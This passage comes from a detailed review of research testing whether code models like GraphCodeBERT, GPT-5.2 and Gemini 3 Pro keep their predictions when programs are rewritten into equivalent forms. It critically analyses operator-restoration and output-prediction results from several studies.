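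This design may explain the failure on the prime test. Alon and colleagues note that two paths have separate vectors even if they differ at only one point in the tree, and that the model cannot represent a path that never occurred in training. Converting a `for` loop to a `while` loop changes the paths that run through the loop, so the model may receive very different input even though the code looks almost the same to a reader.

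One example from an online demonstration is weak evidence of how often this happens. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (Rabin, Bui and colleagues, 2020) measured the frequency with about 2.8 million rewritten Java methods. It used six kinds of rewrite, including renaming a variable, converting a loop, swapping two independent statements and adding an unused variable. It compared code2vec with code2seq, which builds a name out of parts of words, and GGNN, which reads a graph that also records how data flows between parts of the program.

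The rewrites changed between 26% and 73% of the predicted names, depending on the model, the training data and the type of rewrite. Swapping two independent statements produced both extremes, the lowest with GGNN trained on the largest collection of projects and the highest with code2vec trained on the smallest.

These figures overstate how often a rewrite made a correct prediction wrong, because they include cases where one wrong name replaced another, and wrong predictions outnumbered correct ones by nearly three to one before any rewriting. Invariance failure, which counts only correct predictions that became wrong, averaged about 23% for code2vec, 20% for code2seq and less than 5% for GGNN. Fewer than 3% of the wrong predictions became correct.

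The naming task is also a poor test of whether a model follows a program's behaviour. In another example from the 2020 study, code2vec correctly predicted the method name `compareTo`, but predicted `getCount` when the parameter `other` was renamed `var0`. The renaming didn't change what the method did, but `other` is a sensible clue to the name of a method that compares two objects, and a human reader would use it too. Alon and colleagues had already warned that their model depended on variable names because they had trained it on popular projects, where the names are usually good.

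In *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) shrank programs as far as they could by repeatedly deleting pieces and keeping each deletion only if the model's prediction stayed the same. One method from an Android app, `onCreate`, called its parent class's version of `onCreate` and then set up the screen. Their tool reduced its body to `s.onCreate();`, and code2vec still predicted the name `onCreate`, with a score of 0.79 compared with 1.0 for the full method.

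The three researchers describe this as a learned shortcut. It is reasonable for naming, since a Java method that calls its parent's `onCreate` is very probably called `onCreate` itself. But the model's correct answer was not evidence that it had used the rest of the method.

### Restoring a hidden comparison

Ahmed and colleagues chose a task more closely tied to what a program computes. They hid one comparison operator in a Java method and asked a model to restore it, then did the same with an equivalent rewrite. The six possible answers were `==`, `!=`, `<`, `>`, `<=` and `>=`. Their simplest example checks whether two numbers are equal. With different names, it looks like this:

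```java
static boolean same(int x, int y) {
    if (x ___ y)
        return true;
    else
        return false;
}
```

The missing operator in the original code is `==`. After a block swap, `return false` comes first and `return true` second, so the missing operator becomes `!=`. Both operators are grammatical in both versions, and the model never receives the two versions together.

The researchers tested two models trained on code, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. GraphCodeBERT had also learned from information about which variables pass values to which others. For comparison, they tested RoBERTa, a model of the same general type trained on ordinary English text. All three had learned by filling in hidden tokens, so the researchers could test them without further training.

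Block swaps applied only to if-else statements, while operand swaps also applied to conditions in loops. The researchers reviewed all the examples by hand. They also discarded operand swaps that might change behaviour, such as those in comparisons between the results of two function calls, where the order of the calls could matter.

The table shows the share of operators that each model restored in the original, in the rewrite and in both. The average surprisal of the hidden operator, which Ahmed and colleagues call entropy, appears beside each version's accuracy.

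| Rewrite | Model | Original correct | Surprisal, original | Rewrite correct | Surprisal, rewrite | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block swap | RoBERTa | 48.12% | 1.43 | 29.01% | 1.78 | 1.88% |
| Block swap | CodeBERT | 84.64% | 0.55 | 63.65% | 1.43 | 59.04% |
| Block swap | GraphCodeBERT | 87.97% | 0.45 | 68.34% | 1.39 | 65.19% |
| Operand swap | RoBERTa | 52.57% | 1.21 | 12.95% | 1.73 | 10.40% |
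| Operand swap | CodeBERT | 93.47% | 0.24 | 87.97% | 0.48 | 86.83% |
| Operand swap | GraphCodeBERT | 95.32% | 0.17 | 92.14% | 0.35 | 90.66% |

For block swaps, the most informative score is the share of cases where the model restores the operator correctly in both versions. The correct operator always differs between the two, so a model that gives the same answer twice can be right at most once. A model that always answered `==` would restore about 52% of the originals and 27% of the rewrites, but never both. RoBERTa's results are very close to this. It restored 48% of the originals but got both versions right in only 1.88% of cases, which shows that it almost never adjusted its answer to the order of the branches.

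GraphCodeBERT got both versions right in 65.19% of cases, so it must have used something in the surrounding code that differed between them. This is good evidence that it wasn't using the simplest shortcut, which is to predict the most common operator regardless of what the program does.

However, GraphCodeBERT also failed on about 26% of the block-swap cases it had originally solved. These new failures outnumbered the newly solved cases by about seven to one. Random variation between runs is not a plausible explanation, because the model always gives its most probable operator, which is the same each time for the same input. Extra work is not a good explanation either, since a block swap adds no steps to the program.

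### Lower confidence and changed answers in real data

The operand swap doubled GraphCodeBERT's average surprisal at the correct operator, from 0.17 to 0.35, but accuracy fell by only about three percentage points. The model gave the correct operator a lower probability but usually still ranked it first. The block swap tripled surprisal, from 0.45 to 1.39, and accuracy fell by almost 20 points.

Average surprisal alone does not determine how many answers a model gets wrong. In the block-swap test, RoBERTa had an average surprisal of 1.43 on the original programs and restored 48% of the operators. GraphCodeBERT had almost the same average on the rewrites, 1.39, but restored 68%. The average does not show how often a model ranked another operator above the correct one.

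Ahmed and colleagues argue that the models must have relied on meaning rather than frequent patterns, because accuracy held up although the code had become less familiar. These two figures alone do not support that conclusion, since a model that relied entirely on frequent patterns could also become less confident without changing many answers, provided that the correct operator started with a large enough lead. Showing that models use meaning requires cases where frequent patterns point to a different operator from the one that fits the code's behaviour.

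### Results for each operator

The researchers also published GraphCodeBERT's results for each operator, which show where habit and behaviour conflict. The table below converts their counts to percentages.

| Rewrite | Operator in original | Operator in rewrite | Cases | Original restored | Rewrite restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block swap | `==` | `!=` | about 600 | 97% | 71% |
| Block swap | `!=` | `==` | 321 | 94% | 98% |
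| Block swap | `>` | `<=` | 99 | 58% | 9% |
| Block swap | `<` | `>=` | 95 | 69% | 21% |
| Block swap | `>=` | `<` | 26 | 69% | 69% |
| Block swap | `<=` | `>` | 25 | 8% | 36% |
| Operand swap | `==` | `==` | 4,197 | 97% | 98% |
| Operand swap | `!=` | `!=` | 2,984 | 98% | 97% |
| Operand swap | `<` | `>` | 828 | 92% | 67% |
| Operand swap | `>` | `<` | about 310 | 76% | 60% |
| Operand swap | `>=` | `<=` | 174 | 72% | 40% |
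| Operand swap | `<=` | `>=` | 88 | 58% | 11% |

Under the block swap, accuracy fell whenever the rewrite replaced a common operator with a rarer one. It did not fall when the replacement was more common, and for `!=` and `<=` it rose. The samples for `<=` and `>=` are small, but all three pairs show the same pattern. If swapped branches themselves were hard for the models, accuracy should have fallen in both directions.

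After the block swap, the model missed `!=` 175 times and wrongly answered `==` 171 times, so most of the wrong answers for `!=` were probably `==`. In these cases, the model seems to have given the usual operator even though the branches called for the opposite one.

Swapping the operands lowered overall accuracy from 95.32% to 92.14%, but accuracy on the four operators that change under the swap fell from about 84% to 59%. The overall drop is much smaller because about 84% of the cases use `==` or `!=`, which stay the same when the two sides change places (`a == b` becomes `b == a`). A model could often get both versions of those cases right by giving the same answer twice, so only the other four operators test it properly.

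Operator frequency does not explain all of these losses. Swapping operands to turn `>` into `<` replaced a rarer operator with a more common one, but accuracy fell from 76% to 60%. The order of the operands probably matters too, which fits the earlier finding that operand swaps are usually improbable rewrites. In an extreme case, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 53% to 13%, even though the correct answer stayed the same in most of the operand swaps.

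Some of the wrong answers may also be less serious than they appear, because the rest of the program does not always determine the hidden operator. In the earlier function `capped_sum`, for instance, the test would mark `values[i] <= limit` as wrong even though it gives the same result as the original `values[i] < limit`. When the two values are equal, both branches add the same amount.

Ahmed and colleagues report that GraphCodeBERT often erred on whether to include equality, for example predicting `>` where `>=` was correct. Some of those predictions may have produced an equivalent program, and others a program that was wrong only at a single boundary value, but the published totals do not show how many. The totals are also consistent with the model often repeating the original operator, which would reverse the condition. Listing the predicted operator alongside the correct one for each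 error, or running the completed programs, would settle the question.

### What the models used

GraphCodeBERT did better when it could see more of the surrounding code. With only ten tokens on either side of the hidden operator, it got both versions right in 31% of the block-swap cases. With 50 tokens on either side, this rose to 58%, and with the whole method to 65%. The code after the operator mattered most. With only the next 50 tokens visible, the model got both versions right in 55% of the cases.

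The model's performance depended on access to the branches, which a programmer also needs to read to work out the condition. This supports the researchers' interpretation.

Given only the ten tokens after the hidden operator, the model predicted it correctly both before and after an operand swap 69% of the time, even though it could not see the left side of the comparison. Many of these cases used `==` or `!=`, which stay the same when the operands are swapped. The ten tokens may also include the start of a branch, but the result suggests that the model can often predict the operator from local clues.

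In one of the paper's examples of an operand swap, the loop in a search method changes from `while (low <= high)` to `while (high >= low)`. A model could restore the direction of both operators by learning the local rule that `low` is normally smaller than `high`, without working out what the loop does. A model using this rule would even pass the test of giving different answers for the two versions.

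The researchers repeated both experiments after replacing local variable names with names such as `var1` and `var2`, which tests part of this explanation. For block swaps, the share of cases where GraphCodeBERT was correct on both the original and the rewrite barely changed, from 65.19% to 64.64%. For operand swaps, that share fell from 90.66% to 86.11%, and accuracy on the rewrites alone fell from 92.14% to 87.54%. GraphCodeBERT therefore did not depend mainly on local names, though they helped more when the operands were in an unusual order. The renaming left other clues in place, such as method names, numbers and `null`.

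Another change stored the result of the comparison in a new variable, `condition`, and used that variable in the `if` statement. This reduced GraphCodeBERT's accuracy from 87.97% to 77.41% even without a block swap, although the missing operator was the same. With the block swap, accuracy was 58.16%, and the model got both versions right in 52.52% of cases. It could still often connect the comparison with the branches, but less reliably when the code between them was unfamiliar.

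### Conditions the models had not seen

A model might get both versions right because both conditions had occurred in its training data. Ahmed and colleagues searched the training code for exact copies of each condition in the block-swap test. The results for GraphCodeBERT were:

| Condition found in training data | Share of cases | Original correct | Rewrite correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
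| Neither version | 54.97% | 84.28% | 56.72% | 53.11% |
| Original only | 7.22% | 83.72% | 47.67% | 46.51% |
| Rewrite only | 2.52% | 87.5% | 84.37% | 71.87% |
| Both versions | 35.37% | 93.91% | 87.16% | 84.98% |

The model got both versions right in more than half of the cases where neither condition had occurred in training. It cannot have recalled these exact conditions, so some of what it learned carried over to new code.

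But accuracy on the rewrite was much higher when the rewritten condition had occurred in training (about 84% to 87%) than when it had not (about 48% to 57%). Accuracy on the originals varied much less. Part of the difference on rewrites may be due to the kind of condition, since short checks such as `x == null` and `x != null` are likely to occur in both forms and are also easier to restore. The search also looked only for exact matches, so a condition that counts as new may differ from a familiar one by a single name.

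### Distances between whole programs

The last check used vectors for whole programs rather than hidden tokens. A model like GraphCodeBERT represents an entire program as a vector, and programs it treats as similar have vectors close together. Ahmed and colleagues compared each original with two altered versions. One was a correct block swap, and the other exchanged the branches but kept the old operator, so it looked more like the original but behaved differently.

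On average, the equivalent version's distance from the original was about 16% smaller than the non-equivalent version's for GraphCodeBERT and about 28% smaller for CodeBERT. Both differences were statistically significant. If distance depended only on text similarity, the non-equivalent version would have been closer.

The vector may instead have moved further because exchanging the branches without changing the operator produced improbable code. Such code often makes no sense, as when a program uses an object only after finding that it is missing, and programmers rarely write it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need non-equivalent versions that look as natural as the equivalent ones.

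Naik, Patil and colleagues (2022) reached a less favourable conclusion about CodeBERT in *Probing Semantic Grounding in Language Models of Code with Representational Similarity Analysis*. They compared the distances between the model's vectors for programs with the distances between vectors for written descriptions of the problems those programs solved. If CodeBERT represented what programs were for, programs for similar problems should have been close together. The two sets of distances matched poorly in every layer until the researchers trained the model further to find code from a description.

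Naik and colleagues also found that correct programs matched the descriptions better than incorrect ones. But the further training improved both matches about equally, which led them to suspect that the model was learning from the surface form of the code. Their results do not directly contradict the distance experiment, because a model could detect a contradiction between a condition and its branches without detecting that two quite different programs solve similar problems.

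Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, found that 14 newer models of this kind largely ignored some equivalent rewrites and responded strongly to others, so the distance result also does not establish a general property of such models. Kapoor and Khan (2026), in *ExecRetrieval*, instead measured the distance between a written request and a program. They found that newer models often ranked a nearly identical faulty program above the correct one, most often when the fault was a wrong comparison.

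### Whether the models learned meaning

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models learned a robust representation of what code computes, beyond its surface form. Their theoretical argument is that if programmers usually write a given computation in one natural way, a model that learns which code is probable also learns something about which computations are probable. The models had no access to program output, so any meaning they learned must have come from the text alone. Some linguists doubt that this is possible for human language, where meaning also depends on what a speaker intends.

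GraphCodeBERT used the contents of the branches, and it often gave the correct operator for code that nobody would normally write. The experiments rule out the simple explanations that it just gave the most common operator, recalled exact conditions or relied on local variable names.

Whether this counts as learning meaning depends on how strictly "meaning" is defined. Suppose a model has learned that code using `x` often follows `x != null`, and that code creating a new `x` often follows `x == null`. It could then restore many operators in both versions of a program. This knowledge of how conditions relate to actions goes well beyond counting operators, but it is still a pattern in the text and would not let the model work out what an unfamiliar condition does.

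The word "robust" is harder to defend. After the block swap, the models failed on more than a quarter of the cases they had previously solved, and these failures were concentrated where the correct operator was rarer than the original one. GraphCodeBERT restored `<=` in only 9 of 99 cases after the swap. The models appear to have learned some of the relation between conditions and behaviour, but they often chose the more common operator when it conflicted with that relation.

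The same pattern appeared in the next generation of models, which write code instead of filling in single tokens. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, tested ten of them, including StarCoder and versions of Llama 2 and PaLM 2. They cut each program off just after the condition of an if-else statement, asked the model to write the rest, and ran the result against tests. They then repeated this with the condition negated, so a correct completion had to swap the branches.

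For about 16% to 33% of the problems that a model solved in at least one version, depending on the model and the set of problems, negating the condition changed whether the completed program passed. In one example, StarCoder wrote the same branches in the same order for both conditions, so its second program was wrong.

Hooda and colleagues also compared these failures in StarCoder with how often each operator occurred in training code. `>` was 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` reduced the share of programs that passed by about 17 percentage points, while the opposite replacement reduced it by only 1.5. The pairs `==` and `!=`, and `<` and `>=`, showed smaller differences in the same direction. The paper describes this as a possible effect of memorisation, but it measured how common the operators were, not whether the model had seen the particular programs, so the result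 is better evidence that the model relies on common patterns.

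## Predicting what a rewritten program returns

In output prediction, the model states what a function returns for a given input. Researchers get the one correct answer by running the code, whereas a hidden operator can have more than one right replacement.

A question might show the model the earlier function `capped_sum` and ask it to complete this line:

```python
assert capped_sum([3, 8, 5], 6) == ??
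```

In Python, an `assert` statement checks that a condition is true, so the model has to replace the question marks with 14. It can answer directly, or it can reason step by step, writing out the running totals 3, 9 and 14. Rewrites usually lower accuracy much more when the model answers directly than when it reasons step by step.

### CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench

Most of these studies take their programs from two benchmarks. *CRUXEval*, by Gu, Rozière and colleagues, contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with an input and the matching output. The language model Code Llama generated the functions, so they may be more typical of AI-written code than of human code. Every function is named `f`, so a model can't infer what it does from its name.

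The output-prediction part of LiveCodeBench has 479 questions based on 85 human-written solutions to problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Names such as `minimumPossibleSum` often describe the result. Many questions share a program, so rewriting one program can change a model's answers to several questions, and the 479 results are not independent.

The rewriting experiments on these benchmarks compare accuracy but not surprisal. Many of the rewrites are likely less probable than the original programs, but the size of the difference is unknown.

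### Fourteen models on rewritten functions

Spiess and colleagues tested 14 models on CRUXEval. Eleven were open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards. The other three, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were commercial. In one set of rewritten programs, the researchers changed the structure by swapping operands and blocks, converting loops and adding dead code. In another, they replaced every identifier with a common but unrelated name.

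After the structural rewrites, nine of the eleven open models scored within about five percentage points of their original result, and three of those nine improved. The other two, Nemotron models that Nvidia trained to reason about code, lost about 10 and 11 points. Renaming lowered every open model's score, by 1 to 6.5 points.

These small changes in accuracy are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. Several models got fewer than 40% of the original questions right, so they had few correct answers to lose. The weakest fell only from 12.25% to 9.27%, but that is about a quarter of its score. The averages are also net figures, in which new correct answers cancel out new errors. The percentages for the structural rewrites correspond to 712 programs, compared with 800 for the originals, so differences of a point or two may come from the choice of programs.

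The commercial models started much higher. The table shows their accuracy under six conditions. The last three rows cover 684 programs for which the researchers could generate ten new inputs each. On the original questions for those programs, all three models scored within half a point of their scores in the first row.

| Condition | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original programs and inputs | 97.20% | 99.24% | 99.24% |
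| Structural rewrites | 87.92% | 76.40% | 95.79% |
| Renaming | 93.88% | 75.75% | 98.37% |
| Original programs, new inputs | 96.61% | 79.61% | 99.36% |
| Original programs and inputs, changed prompt | 97.08% | 76.17% | 99.42% |
| Original programs, new inputs, changed prompt | 96.87% | 75.98% | 99.33% |

GPT-5.2 lost about 23 points after either kind of rewrite, the largest drop of any model in the study. On its own, this drop would look like strong evidence that an advanced model relied on the familiar form of the code.

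### Why GPT-5.2's score fell

The changed prompt casts doubt on that interpretation. Spiess and colleagues wrote it because some of their new inputs made programs crash, and the standard CRUXEval prompt does not mention crashes. They told the models to report any error the program would raise and to pay attention to value types, and added an example of a crash. For inputs that caused a crash, these changes raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 15% to 81%.

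They then used the same prompt on programs that ran normally. GPT-5.2's score on the original programs with the original inputs fell from 99.12% to 76.17%. This is almost the same as its score after rewriting, so the drop is not specific to rewriting.

GPT-5.2 scored about 76% to 80% under five of the six conditions and 99% under the other. Explaining the 99% score may be more useful than explaining the five lower ones.

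CRUXEval has been public since 2024, so memorisation is one possible reason for the lower scores on rewritten programs and on new inputs.

Memorisation explains the result with the changed prompt less well, because that prompt kept the same program and input, which could still have triggered recall. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 76.17% on the published inputs and 75.98% on new ones, so having seen the published inputs would have given it almost no advantage. Memorisation could still explain this if the model's recall depended on the exact wording of the standard prompt, but that is a stronger assumption.

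The run settings may be a better explanation. GPT-5.2 can write hidden reasoning before it answers, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-5.2*, lists "none" as the default, and its developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, explains that this setting is for faster responses. Spiess and colleagues used the default settings, and their prompts told the models to output only the answer.

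A score of 99% would be surprising for a model that answers without reasoning. *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on CRUXEval with direct answers, and none scored above 72%, while its three reasoning models scored between 93% and 98%. GPT-5.2 is newer than those 17 models, so it could plausibly score 76% to 80% without reasoning, but 99% is more like a reasoning model's score. The whole pattern would follow if the run on the original questions used reasoning and the others did not, though there is no direct evidence that this happened. Repeating all six conditions with the same fixed reasoning effort, and recording how much text the model generated, would test this explanation.

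The default settings could also explain why GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and cheaper model, did better than GPT-5.2 on the rewritten programs. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* gives "medium" as the default reasoning effort for GPT-5. If GPT-5 Nano had the same default, it reasoned before answering, while GPT-5.2 did not.

Spiess and colleagues instead suggest that GPT-5 Nano is a quantised version of GPT-5, meaning it stores its parameters with fewer digits. Earlier work suggests that quantisation can make a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. But this is a guess about how OpenAI built GPT-5 Nano, and it does not explain why GPT-5.2 scored 23 points lower with a new prompt. The researchers also checked whether the new prompt had led GPT-5.2 to predict crashes that did not happen. It had done so for about 4% of the answers that had been correct, and they say the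 causes of the remaining errors are unclear.

### The other two commercial models

GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro had smaller drops, but these are better evidence that rewriting has an effect, because new inputs and the changed prompt barely affected either model. GPT-5 Nano scored about 97% in all four conditions with unchanged programs, but 87.92% after structural rewrites and 93.88% after renaming. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 99% on unchanged programs and 95.79% after structural rewrites. The 88 missing programs cannot account for these drops. Even if both models had answered all 88 correctly in their original form, they would still have scored about 97% and 99% on the original versions of the other 712.

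The cause of these smaller losses is uncertain. The published averages combine all four structural rewrites, so they do not show whether the models had trouble with swapped operands, which add no work, or with dead code, which adds text to read. Results for each type of rewrite would help separate the effect of unusual form from the effect of extra work.

Results on the new inputs also suggest that memorised answers contributed little to most scores. The open models' accuracy changed by less than three points in either direction. Gemini 3 Pro was right on all the inputs for 97% of programs, GPT-5 Nano for 83% and GPT-5.2 for 56%. GPT-5.2's errors were concentrated in particular programs, because if they had fallen at random, it would have got all ten new inputs right for only about 10% of programs.

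### A reported drop of 70%

The largest losses in this literature come from Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*. They applied five rewrites to programs from both benchmarks:

- renaming, usually to a random string such as `eAJMfVcq`
- operand swaps
- block swaps
- conversion of `for` loops to `while` loops
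- partial loop unrolling, which shortens a loop by one or two passes and puts a copy of its body after it for each missing pass

They produced at most two versions of each program for each rewrite, with one change in each version. If a model answered wrongly, they told it so and let it try again, for up to five attempts in total. Two of the models could not handle a second attempt, so they got only one.

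The first version of the paper tested six open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and most changes in accuracy were small. No rewrite lowered any model's accuracy by more than 8 points on either benchmark. A revised version from 2026 tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and reported drops of up to 70%. Some of the largest drops were in the best commercial models.

After loop unrolling on LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder all kept about 30% of their original scores. These models differ greatly in ability, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if unrolling harmed them all to the same degree.

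The pattern would be easy to explain if the researchers counted a program as a failure whenever they could not rewrite it. Loop unrolling only works on programs with a suitable loop. If about 30% of the programs had one, a model unaffected by the rewrite would still appear to lose about 70% of its score.

The results for Qwen2.5-Coder in the first version support this. It scored 62% on the original LiveCodeBench programs and 60% after unrolling. If the 60% covers only the unrolled programs, and these made up 31% of the benchmark, then the model got 0.60 × 0.31, or about 19%, of all programs right. That is 30% of 62%, which matches the revised result.

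The explanation fits the numbers in this calculation, but the researchers may have counted differently. To settle the question, they would need to report how many programs each rewrite applied to and compare each model's scores on those programs before and after the rewrite. Without those figures, we cannot treat the drops as failure rates.

Gemini 3's score of 68.1% after renaming must have a different cause. GPT-5.2 scored 98.5% in the same test, which would have been impossible unless renaming had applied to nearly all the programs. But Spiess and colleagues found that renaming barely affected Gemini 3 Pro and left GPT-5.2 far below its original score. The two studies used different kinds of names and different prompts, and only Orvalho and Kwiatkowska allowed repeated attempts. Because the results conflict on which model renaming affects more, neither is a good basis for ranking the two.

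### Counting answers across several versions

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also counted the programs a model solved in at least one version, original or rewritten. In the first version of the paper, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 62.0% of the original LiveCodeBench programs. This rose to 82.9% when solving a renamed version also counted, and to 93.1% when solving any rewrite counted. The researchers take these increases as a sign of instability, because a model that followed only the program's behaviour would solve either every version of a program or none.

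The reasoning is sound, but the size of the increase depends on how many attempts the model gets. If a model gets a difficult question right half the time, independently on each attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer is 50% with one version, 75% with two and 87.5% with three. Most programs have at least two names to change, so renaming usually provides two extra versions, while loop unrolling may provide none. This probably explains part of why renaming added 20.9 points for Qwen2.5-Coder and unrolling added 5.6.

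Qwen2.5-Coder failed on 38% of the original programs and solved about 55% of those in at least one renamed version, a gain of 20.9 points. If every program had two renamed versions and the model's chances on them were independent, it would have solved about 33% of the failed programs in any given version. That would reduce the gain to roughly 12.5 points.

Its accuracy on the renamed programs was also 62%, so a similar number of correct answers must have become wrong. That implies an invariance failure of about 20%, even though the average did not change. This estimate is approximate because the retries and a possible problem with the denominator also affect it. A proper comparison would give the model the unchanged program the same number of times. The models ran with settings that make their output nearly repeatable, so this control might well show that most of the changes came from the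 new names.

The retries cause a further problem when a function returns only true or false, because telling a model that its first answer was wrong gives away the right one.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also predict the right output by guessing. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska asked the models to explain their answers, then read the explanations for LiveCodeBench. In the first version, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning ranged from 13% for Qwen2.5-Coder to 61% for Llama 3.2, a small general-purpose model.

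The true shares may be higher, since two of the paper's examples of sound reasoning contain mistakes. In one, the function joins the first letters of "an" and "apple", which gives "aa", but the model's explanation gives "an". In the other, a model correctly counts seven whole numbers in the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8, but its explanation lists only six. Both models had already been told that their first answer was wrong.

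A model's explanation is also an imperfect record of how it reached its answer, especially when the answer comes first. In another example, GPT-5.2 had to find the largest product of any group of numbers from −4, −5 and −4. It answered 80, then explained that the product of all three was −80. After being told that 80 was wrong, it gave the correct answer, 20. Working through the products before answering might have prevented the mistake.

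### Unusual structure and misleading comments

Lam and colleagues tested 17 models on all 1,279 questions from the two benchmarks and examined two kinds of change separately. The structural changes gave variables and functions neutral names, made conditions more roundabout, and inserted code that did nothing useful, such as branches that never run. The misleading changes left the working code unchanged but added false statements about it, either as comments or as messages for the program to print. In a third variant, a comment gave a plausible but wrong hint about the result.

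The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when models answered directly.

| Change | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | −2.4 | −8.2 |
| Roundabout conditions | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Useless code | −8.0 | −3.9 |
| All three structural changes | −13.2 | −15.5 |
| Misleading comments | −12.0 | −16.0 |
| Misleading printed messages | −12.3 | −15.0 |
| Plausible wrong hint | −7.1 | −17.8 |

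The roundabout conditions are the most similar to operand and block swaps, and they lower scores by less than two points on either benchmark. This suggests that writing a condition in an unusual way hurts performance little by itself, even for models that answer at once. The combined drop of 13 to 16 points depends largely on the useless code on CRUXEval and on the loss of descriptive names on LiveCodeBench.

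The misleading comments test whether a model relies on comments, which is a shortcut in the sense used here because comments in ordinary programs are usually true. But a false comment can be ordinary English beside ordinary code, so an error caused by one is little evidence of how the model handles unusual code. The paper's abstract lists structural and textual losses together, and a reader could easily take both as evidence about unusual code.

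Telling the models to ignore comments hardly helped when they answered directly. DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.8% on the original LiveCodeBench questions, 39.7% with misleading comments added, and 41.8% when it was also told to ignore comments. The instruction helped more when the model reasoned step by step, raising its score from 70.2% to 82.1%, but that was still below the 92.1% it reached without misleading comments.

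### What step-by-step reasoning does to the losses

Lam and colleagues repeated the tests with the same models, this time asking them to reason step by step before answering. This also raised the models' scores on the original programs, so the table gives the average loss as a share of each model's score on those programs.

| Change | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All three structural changes | 24.6% | 14.6% |
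| Misleading comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| Misleading printed messages | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Plausible wrong hint | 19.7% | 6.2% |

Stronger models tended to benefit more from reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions rose from 69% to 92%, and its accuracy loss from structural changes fell from 19.7% to 4.9%. It therefore did much better on rewritten programs with reasoning than on the originals without it. The loss grew from 22% to 28% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. A model that makes mistakes in its written steps may have more chances to err when the program is longer or stranger.

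When the models reasoned step by step, printed messages were the most harmful of the four changes, probably because the models included them when tracing the program's execution. Unlike a comment, a print statement runs, so a model that works through the program line by line has to trace it too.

Lam and colleagues also tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are trained to reason at length. The structural changes lowered their accuracy by at most 1.75 points on either benchmark. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini's accuracy barely changed.

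However, the reasoning models generated more text for the rewritten programs. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1's average rose from 906 to 1,618 tokens, and o3-mini's at low effort rose from 240 to 543. This resembles the earlier comprehension experiment, in which people took longer over unusual expressions but may not have made more mistakes. The comparison is loose because the rewrites here also made the programs longer, and the models may have used some of the extra tokens to work through useless code.

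The wrong hints still misled some models when they used reasoning. At high effort, o3-mini lost 13 points on CRUXEval and 28 on LiveCodeBench, while DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost about 2 points at most. QwQ-32B usually recovered, but on four of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions it kept rechecking its work until it had produced more than 32,000 tokens. In one case, it calculated the right answer near the start but ended by writing "Hmm" thousands of times.

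*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which is partly by the same researchers, applied these changes to programs from two other websites, GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank. Models that answered directly lost between 4% and 24% of their score after the combined structural changes. Among models that reasoned first, GPT-5 went from 99.5% to about 100% and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.6%. The two groups consist of different models, so this comparison is weaker evidence for the effect of reasoning than the tests that switched it on and off in the same model.

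If a model is wrong when it answers at once but right when it writes out the steps, it can follow the rewritten program, at least with that help. Given these results, a wrong direct answer alone isn't enough to show that a model can't follow the program. Its direct answers may still depend on the code being written in a familiar way, which matters for uses such as code completion, where there is often no time for long reasoning.

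The near-perfect scores of reasoning models may also hide smaller effects. If a rewrite makes a short program slightly harder, a model with capacity to spare can still predict its output correctly. The smaller losses of GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro on CRUXEval suggest that such effects exist, even in models that probably reasoned before answering.

### Longer programs

Harder questions would leave more room for rewrites to make a difference. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) tests models on 400 cases from real programs, but does not rewrite the programs. Models did much better with reasoning switched on. The best result for predicting the final output was 93.0% on shorter inputs and 77.0% on longer ones. The best-performing setting scored below 66% on predicting the program's state at a point during execution.

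Output prediction was therefore still far from solved for long executions in autumn 2026. The newest models in the rewriting experiments above came out in November and December 2025, and later models may lose less accuracy when short functions are rewritten. Equivalent rewrites of programs with long executions would test current models more rigorously.

Spiess and colleagues also found that models are less accurate on longer executions even when the program has not been rewritten. Across their 14 models, accuracy was 59% when the program made at most one decision in its loops and 34% when it made more than 27. The overall relationship was weak, and it was reversed for Gemini 3 Pro. Still, a rewrite that adds steps may lower accuracy simply by making the execution longer.

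The same problem affects a study that could easily be mistaken for evidence about improbable code. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a program would run successfully or stop with an error and, if it would stop, which rule it broke. The programs were in a small C-like language, and the prompt included the language's complete rules. People wrote some of the programs, some were machine translations of human solutions, and some came from a fuzzer, a tool that generates random but valid code.

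Accuracy was sharply lower on the fuzzer's programs than on human-written ones, with average drops of 19 to 33 percentage points for the three best models. The fuzzer's code looks unusual, but its programs are not rewrites of the human-written ones. They are also far longer, with a median of 786 lines compared with 19. Even the shortest has 85 lines, while the longest human-written program has 80. The results therefore cannot show whether accuracy fell because the code was unusual or because it was longer.

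### Familiar code under unfamiliar rules

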